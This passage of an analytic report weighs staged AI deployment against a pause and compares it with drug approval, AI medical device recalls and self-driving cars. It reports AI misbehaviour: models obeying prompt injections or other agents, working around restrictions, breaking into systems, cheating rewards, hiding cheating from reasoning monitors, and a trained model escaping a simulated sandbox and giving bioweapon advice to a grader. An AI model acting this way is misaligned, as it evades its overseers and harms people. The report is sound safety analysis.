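where k measures how dangerous each unit of distance is. The number of steps has cancelled out. If the chance is proportional to the square of the length, the total is roughly

n × k × (D/n)² = kD²/n,

so ten steps carry about a tenth of the risk of one jump.

Suppose a single large jump in capability would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. If ten small steps replaced it and each carried a 5% risk, the total risk would be about 40%. If each carried a 0.5% risk, the total would be about 5%. The lower figure is plausible if developers stop after every step to find out what changed and fix any problems, but much less plausible if they start the next step on a fixed schedule. Anyone who relies on small steps therefore concedes that developers may sometimes have to wait, and also that Yudkowsky is right about large jumps.

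### What has carried over so far

Developers have published some comparisons of the same kind of failure in an earlier and a later model. The table lists examples from the tests and incidents described in previous sections.

| Failure | Earlier model | Later model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a prompt injection within 15 attempts | 5.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 2.0% (Claude Opus 5) | Persisted, but less often |
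| Following improper instructions from other agents on a simulated message board | 52% of runs (GPT-5.6 Sol) | None (GPT-6 Astra) | Disappeared in this test |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is in a test | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) | 41.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | Became more common |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | Not observed before GPT-5.1 | First appeared in GPT-5.1 | New |
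| Persistently working around technical restrictions | Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped | OpenAI's long-running model often continued | Largely new |

The good results are real improvements, but they are weak evidence that lessons carry over to more capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic retrain their models between releases, so a lower rate may come from work done on the new model. To test whether an old fix carries over, a researcher would have to apply it to both models and compare how much it helps each. None of these results comes from such a test. The increase in test awareness also makes the improvements harder to interpret.

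Anthropic's browser safeguards come closer to a test of an old fix on a newer model. The old safeguards gave Claude Opus 4.5 almost no protection. This is consistent with a fix failing to carry over, but the test didn't show how well they had protected earlier models. The new safeguards worked much better, so the company could still correct the problem after measuring it.

A fix can also fail within one model when the task changes. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a case in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026), an interview with 80,000 Hours. In about 2022 he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. His team then trained it to write poetry. It still avoided racism in its factual answers, but it would write horribly racist poems. The team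 had taught Sparrow something narrower than they intended, and they found this out only when they gave it a new task.

Irving remembers disagreeing about this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that if developers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and made it larger, the good behaviour would generalise. Irving thinks better models may generalise better, but he wants developers to depend on this less than they do.

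He expects the largest change when models become better than the people supervising them. A person can usually judge and correct the work of a less capable model, but once models pass that level, they will increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors. If a model misjudges its successor's work, the people in charge may be unable to tell. All the results in the table come from models that are still worse than people in important respects, so they can't show whether the same methods would still work after that change.

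80,000 Hours asked Irving about a more hopeful view, which it attributed to Rohin Shah, his former colleague at DeepMind. On this view, models trained mostly on tasks that last a week or at most a month won't learn to take over the world, because they won't have time to practise it. Irving called this "completely wrong", because a system can build a long plan out of many short tasks. The appliance company's staff do this when they open a new warehouse, without having to practise the whole project first.

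### Answers that may come too late

Irving (2026) published his most urgent version of the argument, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, in TIME on 3 October. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and says that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He uses the figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, to show how many basic questions about AI remain open. He thinks people can't expect to settle these questions before it is too late to change course.

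*Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, lists the four skills Irving thinks an AI would need in order to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He considers these very close to what companies already train models to do. If so, an AI at the critical level may be a somewhat better version of a product people already use rather than a new kind of machine.

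Irving thinks the decisive evidence may arrive with the catastrophe, so a company can't answer him by promising to learn from use and correct its mistakes. Supporters of doing research first can't simply wait for experts to agree either, if experts would agree only after somebody had built the system. Irving wants a pause in AI development now. During the pause, researchers could try to learn about superhuman systems without building one, through mathematical theory and small experiments designed to imitate a supervisor weaker than the model it supervises.

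Like the earlier proposals, this pause would leave existing products in use. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people could keep finding better uses for current models for up to ten years, though he admitted that society would lose some of the benefits of stronger ones.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that AI may not be so dangerous, in part because intelligence is not a single scale and because observation limits what any intelligence can work out. Alexander (2026) responds to his arguments in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

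If Pinker is right about intelligence, there may be no single critical level. An AI might be superb at mathematics but poor at persuasion, and it might have to run slow experiments in the world before it could build a weapon. That would give people more chances to notice and stop it. However, Irving's argument requires only that a system, or a group of systems, be good enough at four particular skills, not that intelligence have a single scale. The need to observe the world would limit such a system less if it could hack into other people's computers and read their observations.

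Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, thinks the technical work is going better than expected. Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner still puts the chance of disaster at one in four. The mathematician Timothy Gowers found Yudkowsky and Soares's book better than he had expected, but he says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he is still far too uncertain to try to persuade anyone of a particular view.

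One can also accept a substantial risk and still oppose a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The author thinks recent progress depends heavily on growing investment and that AI development would be difficult to restart once investors lost their enthusiasm, so a pause meant to last two years might last for decades.

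That is a reasonable warning about the downsides of stopping, but it gives no reason to think that today's safeguards will work on a superintelligent system. It also depends on the risk being moderate. A reader who accepts Irving's 50% figure would need a very strong reason to believe that the opportunity will never return, because a civilisation can start again after pausing for too long but not after going extinct.

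## How deployment changes what safety researchers do

The argument for deploying AI systems today assumes that deployment doesn't crowd out the research needed for better safeguards. The amount of safety research could grow even as it becomes a smaller share of a company's work. If a company grows from 500 staff to 5,000 and its safety team grows from 50 to 100, the team can do about twice as much research, while its share of the staff falls from 10% to 2%. The larger team is good news if the safety problems have stayed the same size, but much less reassuring if the other 4,900 people are building systems that create new ones.

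### What researchers study

Research on AI safety has grown quickly while companies have been deploying AI. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, counting only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety research. Such papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Nobody knows how much safety research would have grown if companies had released no AI systems.

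The table shows the main topics of the 2,182 safety papers.

| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Resistance to inputs designed to fool a model | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Supervising models on tasks that people struggle to judge | 113 | 5.2% |
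| Tests for harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 4.2% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 0.8% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 103 | 4.7% |

Very little of this research uses evidence from deployed systems. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, while 0.8% draw on deployed systems and 1.1% study people. The share that draws on deployed systems is six times as high among AI ethics papers, but still only 4.8%.

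These counts have limits. The language models assigned each paper one main topic from its title and abstract alone, so a paper partly about monitoring may appear under safeguards. Counting conference papers also leaves out much of what companies and institutes publish themselves, including most of the tests for scheming described in earlier sections. Silva is also arguing that AI safety ignores harm to Black people, and chose the narrow definition because companies' own safety frameworks use it.

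Still, the definition reveals a division between safety and ethics research. Silva found several papers showing that toxicity filters, and in one case alignment training, harm people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers present this work as ethics, even though a safety measure causes the harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) searched 6,442 papers for keywords and found that only 9.5% used terms from both fields. People who design filters may therefore never read the research on whom those filters harm.

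Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked more directly at whether researchers study deployed systems. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with authors at five large AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias" and "alignment", then used a language model to check the results. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a language model sorted into eight categories. A company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half a paper.

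Companies' safety research was mostly about alignment and testing, usually before deployment. Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk areas of deployment such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjustment for authorship, the companies had six papers on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and neither group had any on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the collection covered moderation and filtering.

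The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, including those on making models faster or cheaper, not shares of safety research. According to the paper's figures, roughly 115 of the high-risk papers also count as safety research, about a sixth of the safety total. The researchers found these papers by keyword, a method that counts a laboratory study of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) but might miss a study of how nurses use a chatbot. They also left out system cards, where companies report some of their most useful evidence.

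Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk. Commercial incentives can't explain most of the gap, since universities don't sell chatbots and their share was only two percentage points higher. A lack of data may better explain the universities' share.

These figures give some support to the case for deploying now, because products don't seem to have pulled researchers away from alignment. But they also count against supporters' claim that researchers learn a lot from systems in use, since only about 17 of 2,182 safety papers draw on deployed systems. Companies may be learning more than they publish, but unpublished lessons help only the company that learned them.

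### What outsiders can examine

About 38% of Silva's safety papers analyse a model's internals, which outsiders can generally do only if the weights are published. Publishing the weights makes this research possible even if nobody uses the model for real work. A researcher can learn a lot about how models store facts from a small model with no commercial use.

Only the company has records of how people use its product. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The use and effects of their leading models were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which had new questions in 2025 and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

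The ranking of companies also changed. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta has fallen from first in 2023 to last, and OpenAI from second to second-to-last, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). AI21 Labs has risen from second-to-last to first, so a company can evidently sell AI and still be fairly open about it.

Strauss and colleagues think it is rational for companies facing lawsuits and competition to keep detailed logs secret, because the logs could show that a product leaks private data or manipulates its users. Outsiders have to work with a few collections of conversations and the incidents that reach the press. Williams and colleagues, who did not have ChatGPT's private records, used a public collection called WildChat to make rough forecasts. Its conversations are too old to show what people now ask agents to do.

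Anthropic's Clio tool summarises conversations while protecting users' privacy. In 2025 Strauss and colleagues noted that it covered people using Anthropic's own app but not businesses that connect the model to their own software. If the appliance company had built its assistant that way, Clio would not have covered its letters.

One proposal would give outsiders different levels of access to companies' records. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would get some legal protection in return. This seems a sensible compromise, though a limited sample might miss the rare failures that researchers most want to find.

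Researchers who test a company's product without its help take a personal risk. A study described by Stanford HAI found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Companies often used their terms of service to block safety research, or suspended researchers who reported flaws.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting a security flaw and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. Among policies that dealt with AI flaws, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model, and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection. Only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and 17% accepted reports of hallucinations.

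Many companies invite reports of flaws that threaten their own data or property but reject reports of harmful or false answers. A practical reason is that a company can usually confirm that a trick exposes a customer's address, but it could receive thousands of reports of wrong answers every day, many with no obvious fix. Yet most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with these reporting policies concerned what AI systems had said or shown to people.

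Even when one developer welcomes a report, others who need it may not receive it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same trick might work on a competitor's model. A researcher whose trick works on five chatbots may therefore have to fill in five different forms.

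Most complaint forms record only the model's name. Developers also need to know its version and how the person accessed it, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside a coding tool. Without these details, it is much harder to identify a testable failure mode from a complaint.

Longpre and colleagues built a common form for reporting flaws in AI systems. It has six required questions and can send one report to several developers and public databases. It accepts any kind of flaw, following their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design it. The form is promising, but the researchers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

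There has also been some progress on legal protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reporting schemes for other companies, introduced a voluntary "safe harbor" for AI research. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it builds on a 2022 version for ordinary software that many organisations had adopted. HackerOne explains that a company that joins recognises good-faith AI research as authorised. According to CyberScoop, the company also agrees not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does.

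A researcher whose account is suspended halfway through a study can't finish it, even if nobody sues. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends protecting researchers who follow published rules from both lawsuits and account suspensions. Developers could promise this in their own contracts without waiting for a law.

OpenAI now pays for reports of a wider range of problems. In March 2026 it launched a public scheme for reporting safety problems and abuse that don't qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The scheme covers prompt injection and agents leaking data, among other problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which also reports that the company's older security scheme had rewarded 409 discoveries since April 2023. In July OpenAI turned its search for ways around its biological safeguards into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI,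 2026).

These schemes make it easier to find and report a flaw, but they don't give outsiders the usage records. A researcher can show that a trick works on a chatbot without knowing even roughly how many people have used it.

### Money, staff and testing time

Companies with successful products can afford a lot of research. In the data that Strauss and colleagues collected, about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers were about safety, compared with 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. This is only weak evidence that product revenue funds safety research, since investors also fund these companies, and researchers may cite a paper because it concerns a widely used model.

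*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that year. Some researchers also moved from training new models to safeguards and security, while product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

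The move started in April, more than three months before Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins (Fortune, 2026), so it wasn't a response to the break-ins becoming public. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered it at the start of September, together with the company's response to the break-ins.

Anthropic had product engineers to move to security work because it had products, so deployment doesn't always take people from safety. But Anthropic says the security work took priority over other work "(including research)" where necessary. Much of the work was reducing the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocking network traffic and retiring old systems. This makes it harder for someone to steal a model and for a model to escape, but it doesn't help researchers understand why a model would try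 to escape.

The company was worried about attackers who wanted its most capable model, and about how extensively its own staff were using autonomous agents. Internal deployment therefore created some of the extra work. A company that had trained the same model without deploying it would have had fewer agents to watch, although thieves might still have wanted the model.

Other evidence suggests that companies sometimes move faster than their safety checks. OpenAI's team for long-term risks reportedly never received the computing power the company had promised it. Apollo Research had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. Stanford HAI reports that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google was so late with the safety documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Until a late document appears,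 outsiders can't check whether the company skipped any tests, though the delay alone doesn't prove that it did.

Anthropic describes a similar problem in training. Its models practise on sets of tasks called environments, each with a reward for success. By spring 2026 the company was making environments faster than its systems could check them for faults, such as ways to earn the reward by cheating. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company had good monitoring tools by its own account, but not enough capacity to deal with everything they found.

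No study has compared the same laboratory with and without deployment, so the causal claims on both sides are weak. The closest case in Strauss and colleagues' data is Google DeepMind, which went from a pure research laboratory to one that also runs Google's Gemini products. It published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company was protecting its findings from competitors as well as turning to products.

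But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably fewer papers, and they had no product like Gemini to run, so something else probably explains part of DeepMind's drop. The papers covered all of generative AI, so the drop doesn't show that DeepMind did less safety research. It may have done the same amount and published less of it.

### Rivals and release dates

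Pressure from rivals could shorten testing even at a company whose managers would prefer to wait. The 80,000 Hours podcast argues that every week a company holds back a model, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers with a better one. Each company might be happy for all of them to slow down, but none wants to go first. The podcast cites OpenAI, which changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

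Waiting could also set a company back further as AI does more of the research. If OpenAI stopped for a month today, its rivals would gain about a month. If a rival's AI could do all AI research, the rival might make several months' progress in that time. OpenAI already says that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. A company that expects this trend to continue has a strong reason not to extend its tests. The podcast's argument is a prediction, though, and includes no measurement of how many days of testing companies have lost because of competition.

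Companies sometimes hold back work despite competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so this year without first getting their rivals to do the same. Competition can also reward some kinds of safety research, because businesses that put their records into an AI system will pay to keep them private. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind publishes a good deal on privacy and security, which they attribute to its commercial interest in selling secure cloud services.

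Customers are less likely to pay for a safeguard that stops them doing something they enjoy. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits against Character.AI, which makes chatbots with personalities, alleging that its products were addictive and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Meta later loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots. OpenAI removed one of its image generators' restrictions on impersonating real people. These cases suggest that competition helps most with failures that customers hate and may worsen those that are part of a product's appeal, though they don't prove that rivals caused the changes.

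### Symptoms and causes

A release date can lead a company to fix the symptom of a fault instead of its cause. Suppose an appliance company's assistant keeps writing letters that promise customers refunds that don't exist. Its developer can train it on those letters until the promises stop, which might take a week and would bring the count of false refunds to zero before the next release. But if the assistant makes the promises because its training rewards anything that pleases a customer, it may start promising free repairs instead. Searching for the cause might take three months, and the count of false refunds wouldn't fall in that time.

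Training on people's ratings makes models more likely to flatter users, as an update to GPT-4o showed. Strauss and colleagues cite research by Sharma and others, which found that people, and models trained to predict their preferences, tend to prefer convincingly written flattery to better answers.

Anthropic had a problem of this kind in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview. It had introduced a reward to encourage honesty, and the model learned to earn it by adding too many disclaimers. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version without these habits, and changed the environments that had produced them, instead of penalising the disclaimers and notes.

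If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the reasoning for this reason, but it discovered that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. It blamed misconfigured software and, more generally, code that had become messy over time. When it later added a monitor to its training environments, it had to modify the monitor so that models wouldn't learn to evade it.

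To find out how much harm a cause of misbehavior can do if neglected, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. It then tested the model in simulations of situations like those in the summer's incidents, with another model imitating the outside world's responses. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

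The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that the training caused the difference. A developer who responded to a break-in only by making the test environment more secure would leave that cause in place, and the model might do something else harmful to get a reward. But Anthropic chose the 80 environments because they were bad, so the result doesn't show how much harm a few bad ones among thousands would do. The company also doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of the real incidents.

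The experiment didn't measure how often commercial pressure leads companies to treat only the symptoms of a failure, but Anthropic's timetable is slight evidence on the question. By 31 August, Anthropic had added monitors and stronger barriers, restarted its internal and external cybersecurity tests, and resumed most of its reinforcement learning. It still hadn't determined to what extent its models had known that the systems they were attacking were real, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs.

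## Evidence from drugs, medical devices and self-driving cars

General-purpose AI is too new to show how often developers finish research they have postponed, but medicine and transport have longer records. American regulators normally require trials before a company can sell a drug, though they let some drugs onto the market early if the maker promises to finish the research. They clear most AI medical devices without requiring new trials on people. Self-driving cars have gone onto public roads in stages, and California can restrict them when something goes wrong.

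### Drugs approved before the research is finished

A company usually has to test a new drug on people in three phases before selling it. In phase 1, typically a few dozen volunteers take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for side effects and signs that it works. In phase 3, researchers compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in several thousand patients.

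Even phase 3 trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients in a trial take a drug that seriously injures one person in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that none of them will be seriously injured by it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers after approval, and they can add a warning, ask for another study or withdraw the drug. So drug regulators also rely on learning from use, but normally only after the company has shown that the drug works.

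The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced an exception called accelerated approval in 1992. It applies to serious conditions for which patients lack good treatments, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). The FDA accepts a substitute measure, such as a shrinking tumour, if it is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether the benefit exists.

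Drug makers have often been slow to complete the trials meant to confirm a drug's benefit after accelerated approval. According to earlier research that Naci and colleagues cite, nearly half of the drug uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Some of those approvals were presumably too recent for the trials to be due, but trials often finish late, and some drugs stay on sale for long periods without a verified benefit. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* adds that withdrawal can be slow even after a trial has failed to confirm a benefit.

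Even a completed confirmatory trial may not show whether a drug helps patients, because in more than half of accelerated approvals that trial also relied on a substitute measure. Among the cancer uses that the FDA considered verified between 1992 and 2017, only 20% helped patients live longer. A drug can be worth taking for other reasons, such as reducing pain, but substitute measures don't reliably predict those benefits either.

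Naci and colleagues estimated what early access had achieved for people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients took the drugs during the early-access period. Of these, 80% took them for uses that later received regular approval, and 17% for uses that later lost approval. Only 45% took a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit.

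Early access still added an estimated 76,000 or so years of life, roughly five months per patient. But 68% of the gain came from three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer. The model behind the estimate appears to count the years gained from drugs that worked without subtracting any harm from the others, so it is better evidence that the benefits were very uneven than of their total size.

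Starting the later research before approval may help. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished sooner when companies had begun them before accelerated approval. Drugs with larger benefits also had faster trials, so the early start may not explain the whole difference. Requiring an early start still seems sensible, and in 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to do so.

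This is the most direct evidence available on whether companies do the research they promise after release. They often do, but the research may come years late and may not measure what patients care about. Those companies faced a regulator that could withdraw approval, so an AI developer's voluntary promise to study a released model deserves less confidence. Anyone relying on such a promise should ask whether the study has started, what it will measure and what the developer will do if the results are bad.

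Experience with drugs is a weaker guide to how much risk people should accept. Someone dying of cancer may reasonably take a drug that probably won't help, but a customer who asks an untested AI assistant about a broken kettle has much less to gain.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most AI medical devices need far less evidence than a drug before they reach American hospitals. Nearly all go through a route called 510(k), which requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the existing device may itself have had little clinical testing. A gap in the evidence can therefore pass from one product to the next.

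*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared a list of 950 AI-enabled medical devices with the FDA's recall records. By November 2024, manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. Some devices were recalled several times, bringing the total to 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these.

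The recalls tended to come early, with 43.4% of them in the first 12 months after clearance. This was about twice the rate earlier research had found for all 510(k) devices. About 3.4% of the devices had at least one recall within a year. Many problems took a long time to resolve. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If makers recalled 3% of devices with reported validation, for example, they would recall about 8% of those without it. The estimate is adjusted for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

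This association can't show that validation would have prevented the recalls. Devices without it may be recalled more often for other reasons, such as being more complicated. Careful manufacturers may also run clinical studies and build better devices, so requiring a careless one to run a study might not improve its device much. And some companies may have validated a device without reporting that they did.

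*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone programs. This difference is larger than the one between devices without a clinical study (7.8%) and devices with one (2.6%).

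Ren and colleagues then accounted for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical device with no previous safety reports, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Their statistical method pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect, so it may understate a real difference. Still, the strong association in the first study is not a reliable estimate of how many recalls better testing would prevent.

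Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because somebody has to notice a fault before a company can recall the product. In the data from Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may have pushed for faster launches. These companies may also have had more customers to find the faults. A dangerous device with few users and no monitoring could have no recalls. Dolin and colleagues' finding about missing surveillance plans suggests that weak monitoring is common.

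Ren and colleagues found that the most commonly reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them rather than how the software operated. This somewhat supports the claim that certain failures appear only in use, though a small trial with doctors might have revealed many of these problems before the devices went on sale.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

Safety is simpler to measure for self-driving cars than for chatbots or medical software, because researchers can count crashes and divide by miles. But deaths are so rare that their rate is still hard to measure. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers.

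The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and then the test takes much longer. The researchers also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a fleet's failure rate to within 20%, and to detect a rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. The times in the table are for the same hundred cars.

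| What the test has to establish | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |

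Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they happen about 70 times as often. A large pilot could therefore give a developer reasonable evidence about injuries but very little about deaths. The last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

The human fatality rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and the self-driving software will also change during the test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that road testing alone could not establish safety before release, and that even simulations and other methods might leave some uncertainty. They recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise on a schedule as evidence came in. This approach is closer to staged release with conditions than to unrestricted early deployment.

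### The cost of waiting for better cars

The following year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to many more deaths. They compared allowing self-driving cars onto the market once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run in any of the futures they examined. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, early introduction could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

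Much of the gain from releasing a system early can come from what is learned by using it. Suppose human drivers cause 35,000 deaths a year. If cars that are 10% safer took over half of all driving, they would save 1,750 lives a year. If experience on the road made them 90% safer, they would save 15,750. An early release that brought this improvement forward by five years would therefore save far more lives than the slightly safer cars did at first.

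Kalra and Groves's argument assumes that cars improve as they drive more miles, and that the developer would learn much less from a small fleet. It also assumes that improvements reach cars already on the road without introducing new faults. These are versions of the disputed premises about deploying AI. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), the documentation for their model, describes the aim as exploring possible futures, not forecasting. Users supply their own assumptions about how the technology will develop.

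Nobody could use road tests alone to confirm, before releasing a car, that it had reached the 10% threshold for deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's method, demonstrating a 10% improvement would require about 51 billion miles of driving, which would take their hundred cars more than 2,300 years. In *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, an article reposted by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, Kalra said that "no one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety".

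A bad early crash could also delay the technology. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that a public backlash could stop the whole industry. If that happened, releasing cars too soon might lead to more deaths than waiting a few years.

### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but in this case the pedestrian was under the car.

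California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers about three weeks later. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The backlash badly damaged Cruise but didn't stop the industry. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It says they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. A 95% reduction would mean about three serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers.

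These results are evidence that gradual deployment can produce a much safer product than the one it replaces. Waymo chose the method and did the analysis, but it used crash reports that federal rules require. The method is described in peer-reviewed papers, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times independently analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

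Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, and combines results from different versions of its software. Millions of miles driven with older versions could therefore mask a recent fault. The company also acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over 271 million miles, so one or two fewer could easily be due to chance.

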